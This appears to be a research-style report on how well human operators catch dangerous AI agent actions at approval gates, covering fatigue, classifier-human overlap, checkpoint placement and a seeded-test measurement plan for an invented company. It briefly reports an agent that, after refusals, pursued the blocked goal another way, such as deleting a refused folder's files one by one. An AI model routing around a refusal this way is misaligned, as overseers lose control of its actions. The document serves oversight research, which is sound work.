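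Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, reports that people whose work with AI required close oversight put 14% more mental effort into their jobs and had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Close oversight meant, for example, reading and interpreting a model's text rather than letting an agent complete administrative tasks. Futurism's *Workers Are Cooked* reports that the survey also identified constant task switching as a main cause of fatigue. One senior engineering manager described bouncing between AI tools and checking every small thing twice.

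In the survey, workers with "brain fry" also reported 33% more decision fatigue, 11% more minor errors and 39% more major errors (Allwork.Space, *Heavy AI Use Is Causing Brain Fry Among Workers, Study Finds*, 2026).

These figures are all correlations between people's own answers. Nobody counted the errors, and people who oversee AI often don't know about the ones they missed. The question about fatigue also named AI as the cause, so respondents had to decide what had tired them. Someone going through a hard year at work might report more fatigue and more mistakes for reasons unrelated to AI. The workers most at risk used several tools or oversaw several agents, and Axios quotes one of the researchers as saying that the fatigue was affecting people seen as high performers. Such people may have more demanding jobs. The survey is fair evidence that overseeing AI can feel exhausting, but it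 can't show how many dangerous actions a tired operator would approve.

### Patent examiners with half the time

Patent examiners provide much better evidence about the effect of time per case. In the United States, an examiner who cannot give reasons for rejecting an application must grant it. Granting is therefore quicker than rejecting, as approving usually is when a person reviews an AI system's actions.

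*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) studied examiners at the US Patent Office, who get less time per application each time they move up a grade. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours at the lowest grade in the study and 23.4 at the highest. For simple tools, the allowance falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2. The study covered more than a million applications and about 9,000 examiners, and compared the same examiners at different grades. Supervisors assign applications almost at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners should not have received better applications.

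Examiners' grant rate rose by 18.6 percentage points as their time per application roughly halved. After controlling for years of experience, the increase was about 10 points. Experience alone does not explain the rise well, because the grant rate jumped at each promotion and then tended to fall while the examiner stayed at that grade. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learned to prepare better rejections in the time they had, until the next promotion cut that time again.

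Examiners mainly gave up the rejections that take the most work. An examiner can reject an invention as already known by finding one earlier document that describes it, but often has to piece together several documents to reject it as obvious. The share of rejections based on obviousness fell by five percentage points between the lowest and highest grades. The equivalent task at an approval gate would be catching a request that is dangerous only in combination with the agent's earlier steps. Participants in the study by Hossain and colleagues often missed such requests even with a full log, and these would probably be the first that an operator short of time stopped catching.

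The additional patents also seem to have been weaker. Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices spend more on each application. Inventions patented by examiners at the highest grade were seven percentage points less likely to also receive patents in both places than those patented by examiners at the lowest. Foreign decisions are only a rough guide to whether a US patent is valid, but we would expect this lower rate if hurried examiners were approving applications they should have rejected.

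Promotions to the top levels also bring less supervision, which could make examiners more lenient. However, grant rates also rose after earlier promotions, which did not change the formal rules on supervision, though informal supervision may still have loosened. The study covers work that takes many hours per case, so it can't show whether a command needs 20 or 60 seconds of review. It supports the narrower conclusion that when reviewers have less time and approval is the easier choice, they approve more, including more of what they should refuse.

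### How nuclear engineers estimate the effect of fatigue and haste

Safety analysts at nuclear plants use human reliability analysis to estimate how often people will make mistakes when they are tired and short of time. One widely used method is SPAR-H, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2005.

The method starts with a base error probability of 1% for diagnosis, meaning working out what is happening, and 0.1% for carrying out an action. The analyst then multiplies the base by factors for eight influences, including available time, stress, complexity, training and fitness for duty, which covers fatigue. For a diagnosis, barely adequate time multiplies the probability of error by 10 and degraded fitness multiplies it by 5. Judging an approval prompt is closest to diagnosis, so a tired operator with barely enough time would have an error probability of

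1% × 10 × 5 = 50%.

If the situation is also highly complex, which brings another factor of 5, the result would be an impossible 250%. When three or more influences are unfavourable, SPAR-H therefore uses a correction. With b for the base probability and M for the product of the factors,

error probability = b × M ÷ [b × (M − 1) + 1],

which gives 72% in this case.

These numbers shouldn't be applied directly to approval gates, because the factors come largely from expert judgement and older methods, and they describe trained crews who follow written procedures. The base error rate of 1% is also far below the 83% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers missed early in a session. The method is more useful as a checklist, and as a warning that fatigue and time pressure may do much more damage together than either does alone. An employer who lets the queue grow towards the end of a shift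 creates this combination.

### When more review lets more danger through

Because every prompt uses up some of the operator's attention, sending more actions for approval could make the whole system less safe. Turan built a simulation to explore this, using the same 125 actions that the three simulated reviewers had labelled. A guard, which is a program that scores each action's risk, sends the riskier actions to a reviewer and lets the rest run. The reviewer's reliability, r, is the chance of catching a dangerous action after n reviews:

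r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − K))

K is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews before reliability starts to fall. If K is 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls to 80% at the 35th review and 50% at the 50th, and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards.

A dangerous action can get through because the guard fails to send it for review or because a tired reviewer approves it. Sending more actions for review reduces the first risk but increases the second. For three levels of capacity, the table shows what share of actions to send for review so that the fewest dangerous ones get through.

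| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A smaller, invented example shows the mechanism. An agent proposes 100 actions, ten of them dangerous and evenly spread, and the reviewer's capacity is 25. If the guard sends the reviewer all 100, the reviewer approves 4.4 of the dangerous ones on average, mostly late in the sequence. If the guard sends only 40, including nine of the dangerous ones, it misses one and the reviewer approves about 0.5 more on average, so the total let through falls from 4.4 to about 1.5.

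While reliability is falling, each extra prompt makes every later review two percentage points less reliable. If five more dangerous actions are still to come during that decline, the reviewer will catch an average of 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 fewer of them. With the reviewer currently at 80% reliability, the extra prompt is worth sending only if the action has more than a 0.1 / 0.8 = 12.5% chance of being dangerous, which is rarely true of a routine command.

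But Turan assumed the decline rather than measuring it. The simulation shows what would happen if reviewers tired in this way, and Turan calls for a study of real reviewers to check whether they do. The formula also leaves out recovery, so a lunch break would make no difference. The English mammogram readers showed no clear decline over as many as 200 cases, which is some field evidence against such a steep fall. The catch rate among Anthropic's testers did fall by about 70% in relative terms, close to the formula's 80%, but the early and late figures came from different people.

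An even bigger problem is that the simulated reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. Suppose the reviewer in the invented example catches 17% in the first 50 reviews and 5% after that. Sending all 100 actions then lets 8.9 dangerous ones through, and sending 40 lets 8.5 through. The advantage of sending fewer shrinks from almost three dangerous actions to less than half of one. Protecting the reviewer's attention therefore helps much only if a fresh reviewer catches a good share of the dangerous actions.

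The best shares in the table can't be used as targets either, because 83 of the 125 actions counted as dangerous. A guard that sends 64% of the actions for review is sending roughly as many as there are dangerous ones. In a real queue, where nearly every action is safe, the best share would presumably be much lower. The best share also depends on how well the guard ranks actions by risk. Turan's guard ranked them so poorly that, to avoid missing any dangerous action, it had to send nearly every safe one for review too.

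The general point still holds despite these objections, though the size of the effect is unknown. If reviewers get worse at spotting dangerous requests as prompts accumulate, each routine prompt makes them slightly more likely to approve the next dangerous one. People can also increase the number of prompts deliberately, so an unexplained surge deserves investigation.

### From catch rate to protection

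The protection that an approval gate gives depends on how many dangerous actions reach the operator as well as on the catch rate:

protection = share of dangerous actions that reach the operator × catch rate

If a user's allow-rules let 30% of dangerous actions run without a prompt, an operator who catches 80% of the rest stops only 56% of the total.

The expected number of misses depends on the number of prompts. An operator who answers 60 prompts an hour sees 480 in an eight-hour shift and 120,000 in 250 shifts. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, 120 of those prompts are dangerous. An operator who catches 80% will approve 24 of them, and one who catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did overall, will approve about 104. Even the better operator may be inadequate if a single miss could destroy a production database, so an employer has to consider the number of misses as well as the percentage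 caught.

### A person and a classifier that miss the same commands

Many organisations put an automatic classifier in front of the operator or behind them, and hope that one will catch what the other misses. If the two were independent, their miss rates could simply be multiplied. In Anthropic's experiment, where testers and the classifier judged the same 1,053 commands, the classifier missed 11.0% and the testers missed 86.4%. Independence would mean that both missed

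11.0% × 86.4% = 9.5%.

Testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, or 15%, but only six of the 116 that it missed, or 5%. The other 110, or 10.4% of all the commands, got past both. If testers had done equally well on both groups, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. That shortfall of about 10 is a small share of all the commands, but it is larger than the six they caught. The gap between the two refusal rates is unlikely to be chance, although with only six catches the true rate for missed commands could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

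The likely explanation is that some commands are hard for everybody. The testers and the classifier didn't influence each other, but a harmless-looking setup script can mislead both. Anthropic has not published the commands that both missed, so outside readers can't check this.

How the two are combined matters far more than whether they are independent. The table applies the paired results to four arrangements.

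| Arrangement | Commands stopped | Share of 1,053 |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 143 | 13.6% |
| Classifier alone | 937 | 89.0% |
| Either one can stop a command | 943 | 89.6% |
| Person has the final say on what the classifier blocks | 137 | 13.0% |

In the third arrangement, adding a person to the classifier stops six more commands. In the fourth, the person can overrule the classifier, and the combination does slightly worse than the person alone. The fourth result is a pessimistic estimate because the testers saw an ordinary prompt with no sign that a classifier had objected, and a clear warning would probably have made many of them refuse. But an employer who lets operators release blocked actions still needs to test how often they release dangerous ones.

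An employer shouldn't count an operator as a second, independent layer of protection without measuring how many of the classifier's misses the operator catches. Even a good operator may catch few of them. Suppose an operator catches 80% of all dangerous actions but only 30% of those a classifier misses. If the classifier misses 11% of dangerous actions, 7.7% get through both, compared with the 2.2% expected if their misses were independent. To measure this, an employer can include dangerous actions that the classifier is known to miss in its seeded tests, and report the operator's catch rate on them separately.

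Reviewers might do better than the testers if a classifier left them with fewer prompts. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and the classifier blocks 89% of the dangerous ones and 0.4% of the rest, the rates from Anthropic's tests. A reviewer who sees only the blocked actions gets about 49 prompts, about nine of them dangerous. Dangerous actions are then no longer rare among the prompts, the reviewer sees little repetition, and there is time to open files and check what the user asked for. All three changes should help, given what is known about rare targets, habituation and time pressure.

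There is little direct evidence for this benefit. In Yan's simulated day, people who shared the work with an AI model saw fewer prompts but blocked slightly less of the overreach, although the session was short and a full shift could give different results. Fewer prompts also can't help if the classifier allows a dangerous action and the software runs it, because even a careful, well-rested reviewer never sees that action.

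### Where to put the approvals

Employers can also cut the workload by choosing better moments to ask for approval. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied when people should check an agent's work on a long task. Checking only at the end is risky because errors accumulate. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, a ten-step task comes out right only about 35% of the time. Checking every step takes so long that, one participant remarked, people might prefer to do the task themselves.

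Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people use existing agents. When a result looked wrong, participants usually went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the rest. The researchers turned this sequence into a model that assigns a time to each stage and a probability of success to each step. The model works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that minimise the expected total time. It places more checkpoints where the agent is less reliable or where redoing the work would take longer.

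They then tested it with 48 people from a university community, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task both with the model's checkpoints and with a single check at the end. Checkpoints cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 81% of participants preferred them. Each check was also 38% quicker, because people had fewer steps to review at once.

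Checkpoints reduced the time taken by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it went wrong late. An early mistake spoils all the work built on it, so it leaves much more to redo than a late one.

The study measured time, not how many dangerous actions people stopped. It compared checkpoints with a single final check, whereas manual approval in a coding agent is closer to checking every step. The model also assumes that people recognise an error when they check, but participants in the earlier eight-person study missed an error in five of 40 trials. In the main experiment, six of the seven trials contained an error, which gave participants good reason to look carefully.

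The most important difference is that these checks come after the agent has acted. That works for a shopping cart, where the user can remove the wrong item, but if the agent has deleted a database, a check one step later comes too late to help. A model that minimises time would also assign little value to checks near the end of a task, which is often when a coding agent publishes or deletes something. Zhou and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest studying compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

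An employer could combine the two ideas by requiring approval before irreversible actions and checking reversible work at longer intervals. Suppose only 24 of the 80 prompts an hour in the queue example are for irreversible actions. The reviewer could spend 90 seconds on each instead of 40, and the mean wait would still fall from 320 seconds to 135. If the extra time raised the catch rate from 50% to 60%, the reviewer would catch more dangerous actions overall as long as those 24 prompts included more than 83% of them. With a smaller share, the catches lost on actions that no longer need approval would outnumber the extra catches.

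## A measurement plan for one eight-hour shift

The company in this example and all its figures are invented. Twelve reviewers approve or refuse actions for agents that serve the company's customers. Each reviewer works eight hours, plus an hour of breaks, and answers 60 prompts an hour from their own queue. The total of 480 prompts per reviewer is high but not unrealistic. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes users who switched approvals off to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

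The company wants to know whether its operators catch fewer dangerous actions late in the shift and, if so, what to change. It uses seeded tests for 2% of the prompts. Together the operators answer 12 × 60 × 8 = 5,760 prompts per shift, which include about 115 tests, or 58 in each half.

### How much one shift can show

By the usual sample-size formula, detecting a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% takes 106 tests in each half, or about two shifts of data. Detecting a fall from 70% to 55% would take 163 tests in each half, or nearly three shifts.

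These figures are too low, because each operator takes about ten tests per shift and some operators' performance falls more than others'. Suppose the size of the fall has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across operators. With 12 operators, the average fall is then uncertain by 10 ÷ √12 ≈ 2.9 points, however many shifts the company records. The company would need about 200 tests in each half, or three and a half shifts, to detect the fall from 17% to 5% as reliably as before. Adding operators would help more than testing the same 12 for longer, at least if the company wants its conclusions to apply to future hires too.

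### What to log for every prompt

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Codes for the operator, the agent and the task | Compares people with themselves and groups related prompts |
| Everything the prompt showed | Separates a change in the operator from a change in the prompt |
| Whether it was a seeded test, and which one | Gives the catch rate |
| A risk rating by someone other than the operator | Shows whether risky prompts still get more time |
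| Times of the request, alert, opening, last scroll or file opened, and decision | Separates waiting time from review time |
| Number of prompts waiting when this one opened | Shows pressure from the queue |
| Clock time, hours worked, prompts answered, time since the last break, prompts since the last test | Separates the effects of time |
| Approval, refusal or timeout, with a reason for each refusal | Keeps changes of mind out of the false-alarm rate |
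| What the agent did next | Shows whether a refusal prevented the harm |

Recording what each prompt showed matters because operators may judge the same request differently when they see different information about it. Hossain and colleagues compared four interfaces for this reason. If the company redesigns its prompts in March and the catch rate rises in April, the redesign may explain the rise even if operators are no more alert. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing reviewers an action's proposed effects, the checks already made, the remaining uncertainty and the decision required. The log could note which of these four items each prompt contained.

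Wang and colleagues also advise analysts to treat each task as a cluster, because the steps within it are related. If an agent makes 30 requests while tidying one database, those requests form one cluster, not 30 independent observations of the operator.

The last row covers agents that try another approach after a refusal. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that an agent had done this after several refusals, leaving the practitioner unable to tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set. If an operator refuses a command to delete a folder and the agent then deletes the files in it one by one, the log records a catch even though the files are gone. Linking each refusal to the agent's later requests would reveal this.

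Fatigue checks take little time. Operators rate their sleepiness from 1 to 9 at the start of the shift, before and after each break, and at the end. With three breaks, that makes eight ratings per person. They also take a three-minute reaction test at the start, before and after lunch, and at the end. At the start, they report how long they slept and when they woke up. Before each break, they rate how carefully they have been reading. They give this rating before learning any test results, because the results would influence their answer.

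### Reading one shift hour by hour

All 12 operators start at 8 a.m. They take 15-minute breaks after the second and sixth hours of work and a 30-minute lunch after the fourth. The waiting times in the table come from the standard queue formula. The company should record the mean review time, because utilisation depends on it, along with the median and percentiles.

| Hour of work | Tests caught | False-alarm rate | Mean review time | Mean wait | Utilisation |
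|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 14 (71%) | 3.5% | 42 s | 98 s | 70% |
| 2 | 11 of 15 (73%) | 3.3% | 40 s | 80 s | 67% |
| 3 | 9 of 14 (64%) | 3.1% | 39 s | 72 s | 65% |
| 4 | 10 of 15 (67%) | 2.8% | 37 s | 60 s | 62% |
| 5 | 10 of 14 (71%) | 3.1% | 39 s | 72 s | 65% |
| 6 | 8 of 14 (57%) | 2.3% | 34 s | 44 s | 57% |
| 7 | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1.7% | 29 s | 27 s | 48% |
| 8 | 6 of 14 (43%) | 1.3% | 25 s | 18 s | 42% |

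An analyst might read the table aloud to the manager like this:

Operators decided faster as the shift went on, in 25 seconds instead of 42. This cut waits from 98 seconds to 18, and by the last hour operators were busy less than half the time. Judged only by the queue, the afternoon went well, but operators were taking less care than in the first hour. A long queue doesn't explain the faster decisions, because the queue was longest in that first hour.

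Operators caught 40 of 58 tests (69%) before lunch and 31 of 57 (54%) after it. The fall may not be real, because the 95% interval runs from a fall of 32 points to a rise of 3. The rate for any single hour is weak evidence, since two more catches in the last hour would have raised its rate from 43% to 57%.

"The false-alarm rate is a more reliable estimate, because we have about 2,800 ordinary prompts in each half. It fell from 3.2% to 2.1%, a drop that chance alone would rarely produce. Catches fell too, so d′ hardly moved, from 2.35 to 2.15. I suspect people became more willing to approve, or stopped reading some of the prompts. Hour five looks almost like the morning again, so lunch may have helped. But everybody had lunch at the same time, so a change in the agents' requests at one o'clock could also explain it."

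The analyst's intervals are still slightly too narrow because they treat the 12 operators' decisions as independent. The analyst also counts every real prompt as safe when calculating the false-alarm rate. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, about six prompts in the shift are miscounted, which hardly changes the rate.

### Separating hours worked, prompts seen and clock time

By 3 p.m., every operator has worked for six hours and answered 360 prompts. Because hours worked, prompts answered and time of day increase together throughout the shift, no statistical method can determine from this shift alone which of them caused the late decline. The company has to vary them separately to find out.

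Staggered start times help separate the effect of hours worked from the effect of time of day. If four operators start at 7 a.m., four at 9 and four at 11, then by 3 p.m. they have worked for roughly seven, five and four hours. If only the early group is missing more tests, long hours are the likely cause. If all three groups are doing equally badly, the time of day is the more likely cause. All three groups must draw their prompts at random from the same stream, as the Swedish telephone nurses in effect did with their calls.

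Staggering has a limit, because an early start can itself shorten sleep. If the 7 a.m. group does worse at 3 p.m., the cause may be lost sleep rather than seven hours of work. Rotating everyone through the three start times controls for differences between people, but not for sleep lost to early starts. The sleep questions and the first reaction test of the day show whether lost sleep is likely to affect the results.

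Varying when operators take breaks separates the effect of total hours worked from the effect of time since the last rest. The company could randomly assign each operator a morning break after 90, 120 or 150 minutes of work. Two hours into the shift, some operators would then have recently returned from a break, while others would not yet have had one.

To separate the effect of prompts seen from the effect of hours worked, the company can vary the morning's workload. Six operators get 45 prompts an hour until lunch and six get 75, then everyone gets 60. After lunch the two groups have worked equally long and face the same pace, but one has seen 180 prompts and the other 300. If the 300-prompt group catches fewer tests, habituation becomes a more plausible explanation, though a rushed morning may also have tired them. The groups swap morning workloads the next day.

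The positions of the tests should be random too, and so should the choice of test at each position. If every prompt has an independent 2% chance of being a test, the average gap is 50 prompts, but half the gaps are 35 or shorter and 13% are over 100, so operators can't predict the next test by counting prompts. A fixed rule of one test in every block of 50 would be easier to administer, but an operator who had just seen a test could relax until the next block.

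A mixed-effects probit regression can then estimate the separate effects. It predicts whether the operator refuses a prompt, using both tests and ordinary prompts, and allows for differences between people:

z(chance of refusal) = a + b₁H + b₂N + b₃B + b₄Q + b₅C + uᵢ + D × (d + g₁H + g₂N + g₃B + g₄Q + g₅C + vᵢ)

H is hours worked, N is prompts answered, B is hours since the last break, and Q is prompts waiting. C is clock time, which in practice needs a separate value for each part of the day. D is 1 for a seeded test and 0 for an ordinary prompt. The term uᵢ describes how readily operator i refuses actions in general, and vᵢ describes how well that operator tells dangerous actions from safe ones.

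For an ordinary prompt, D is 0 and the bracketed term disappears, so the b values describe changes in the false-alarm rate. The value d is the average operator's d′ when the other measures are zero, and the g values describe how d′ changes with those measures. For example, if g₁ is −0.05 and prompts, breaks, queue and time of day are held constant, d′ falls by 0.05 with each hour of work, or 0.4 over the shift.

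Holding the queue constant can hide part of the effect of long hours. If tired operators slow down, their queues grow and the longer queues make them hurry, so the hurry is one way long hours do harm. The analyst should fit the model with and without Q and report both results. The model also needs far more data than one shift provides. This shift produced only 44 misses, while 20 shifts would provide about 2,300 tests.

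### Three patterns and what to do about each

The next table shows three ways the last two hours could differ from the first two, averaged over 20 shifts. Only the catch rate directly measures whether protection has got worse; the other measures help explain why.

| Measure | First two hours | Last two: faster decisions | Last two: slower, with lapses | Last two: growing queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
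| Catch rate | 70% | 45% | 52% | 69% |
| False-alarm rate | 3.2% | 1.5% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Mean review time | 40 s | 25 s | 48 s | 40 s |
| Decisions too fast to have read the prompt | 5% | 35% | 5% | 5% |
| Decisions over three times the usual length | 4% | 4% | 11% | 4% |
| Prompts per operator per hour | 60 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Utilisation | 67% | 42% | 80% | 89% |
| Mean wait | 80 s | 18 s | 190 s | 240 s |
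| Mean sleepiness (1 to 9) | 3 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

#### Faster decisions with fewer catches

Operators who decide in 25 seconds also miss more tests, so greater skill does not explain their speed. The rise in unread prompts from 5% to 35% explains nearly all of the fall in the catch rate. If operators catch nothing in the prompts they don't read, that rise alone would cut the catch rate from 70% to about 48%. The operators are not especially sleepy and the queue is short, so habituation fits best, followed by overtrust.

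The company should therefore change the prompts before it changes the hours. It could take routine requests out of the queue and give irreversible ones a different layout and way of answering. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking a question at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" To test the diagnosis, the company could give the new prompts to six operators chosen at random. If habituation is the cause, their late catch rate should rise well above that of the other six. If a break restores the catch rate just as well, time on task is the better explanation.

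Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so managers should not assume that the quick approvals show that operators have come to trust the agents. If the company ranks its operators by prompts cleared, it should stop ranking some of them and see whether they slow down.

#### Slower decisions with long lapses

Here operators take longer to decide but miss more, and the share of very long decisions has nearly tripled. False alarms have barely changed, so d′ has fallen from about 2.4 to 1.9. Together with a sleepiness rating of 7, this suggests that the operators are too tired to judge well, which stricter instructions would not fix.

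The company should first check what operators did during the long decisions. More lapses in the reaction test would support a diagnosis of fatigue. Tired operators should rest, and in the meantime the company can send irreversible requests to operators who started their shifts later. If the operators' catch rate recovers after a 20-minute break, time on task was probably the main cause, and shorter sessions should help. If it recovers only after a day off, lost sleep is more likely, and the company should look at its rota.

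Mitchell and colleagues propose that a missed test could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Applying this to every test would interrupt operators too often. An operator who catches 70% of tests and takes ten per shift will miss about three on an ordinary day, so the 12 operators would take about 35 unplanned breaks between them. A missed test is a better trigger when the danger in it is unmistakable. If a fresh operator catches 98% of such tests, a miss is unusual enough to justify a break.

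#### Steady decisions behind a growing queue

In the last pattern, the operators work as well at the end of the shift as at the beginning, but the agents send a third more requests and the average wait triples. At 80 prompts an hour, the average wait would eventually reach 320 seconds.

The team receives 960 prompts an hour (12 operators × 80 prompts), so adding four operators or cutting prompts by a quarter would bring each operator back to 60. Rest and training would not shorten this queue. If waits then shorten after either change and the catch rate stays the same, the diagnosis was right. Until then, the software should check that nothing has changed since the agent made its request, because some approvals will come several minutes later.

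A growing queue can lead to the first pattern if operators start to hurry, so the order of events matters. If waits grew at 2 p.m. and reviews became shorter at 3, the queue probably caused the haste, and the company needs extra operators more than new prompts. If reviews became shorter while the queue was already short, as in the invented shift, extra operators would only create more spare time.

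### How the measurements change the work

If one real prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, the tests make dangerous-looking prompts about 20 times as frequent, which probably raises the catch rate. The company can estimate this effect by making tests 2% of prompts for some operators and 0.5% for others. If the first group catches 70% and the second 60%, the catch rate without tests is probably below 60%. The 0.5% group needs four times as many shifts to get the same number of tests.

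Immediate feedback would probably raise the measured rate further, so the company could hold back results until the end of the shift during the measurement period and give them immediately at other times. It can also use the log of prompts since the last test to check whether operators are more careful just after one. The reaction test may also refresh operators, so a few should skip it each day for comparison.

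Operators will also learn to recognise the tests. Twenty shifts need about 2,300 tests, so each one in a library of 200 would appear more than 11 times on average, and operators may describe them to each other. Pistillo and colleagues think that seeded tests plausibly overstate how much reviewers catch in real work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. The company can look for this effect by comparing catch rates on new and old tests. It can also ask operators, after they decide, whether they thought a prompt was a test. It should tell them that tests exist, because a secret programme would damage trust as soon as somebody noticed it.

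Operators can game any speed target. An operator with a target for waiting time can open each prompt at once, which stops the clock, and read it later. The log then shows short waits and long reviews that look careful. If there is a minimum review time, an operator can decide quickly and wait for the minimum to pass before approving, which would appear in the log as a cluster of approvals just above the minimum. The safest course is to set no individual latency targets and to check the catch rate whenever speed changes.

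Measuring five things in each of eight hours gives 40 results, and at the usual 5% threshold about two of them will look significant even if nothing has changed. The company should therefore decide in advance which comparison matters most, such as the catch rate in the first and second halves of the shift, and what result would make it act. The tests take little of the team's time, about 77 minutes per shift in total for 115 tests at 40 seconds each.

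### How the plan compares with published lists

| Source | Indicators it proposes | What the plan lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ghanem | Catch rate on seeded faults over time, review time against the time available, queue depth, overrides against the machine's error rate, time to halt | Judgements recorded before seeing the machine's answer; practice at stopping an agent |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Review time, disagreement with the agent, requests for more information, missed tests | Analysis of how the agent's writing style changes |
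| Pistillo and colleagues | Share of seeded flaws that pass both monitors and people, time from action to remedy | Dangerous actions that never reach an operator |
| Chan and colleagues | Share of sabotage attempts detected, time spent on oversight, defects by level of oversight | Defects that come to light later |
| *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* | Detection, quality of intervention, time, mental load, recovery | Whether the work recovers after a refusal |

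The lists agree that the main thing to measure is detection. Ghanem, Mitchell and colleagues want to plant known faults and see whether people find them, as do Pistillo and colleagues. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose a similar experiment in which an AI system is told to sabotage research and the organisation counts how many attempts it detects. The short list in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) also starts with detection.

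Regulators in other fields already require such tests. Pistillo and colleagues point to American airports and to clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results or face sanctions. They found no published equivalent for the people who review what an AI company's automated monitors flag. Anthropic said it had not extensively evaluated this human review, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

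None of the first four lists includes a false-alarm rate for the reviewers, so an operator who refused everything would have a perfect catch rate under any of them. Ghanem comes closest by comparing how often people override the machine with how often it is wrong, and argues that someone who never overrides an imperfect machine is not reviewing. This argument holds over a long period but not over one shift. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, an operator who answers 480 prompts in a shift has a 62% chance of seeing no dangerous ones, and in that case would be right to approve everything.

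This plan tests only the actions that reach the operators. Seeding faults among all of an agent's actions, as Pistillo and colleagues propose, would also show how many dangerous actions bypass the operators. It is one of the first additions worth making.

The other addition is to follow up real decisions, which would help check the tests. Chan and colleagues suggest recording how many AI outputs later prove defective and comparing them by the level of oversight they received, though they rank this among their most laborious measures. In the invented company, operators would approve about two real dangers per shift, or 540 in 250 shifts. If a tenth of those came to light, the company could sort 54 real misses a year by hour of the shift and see whether they cluster where the tests predict.
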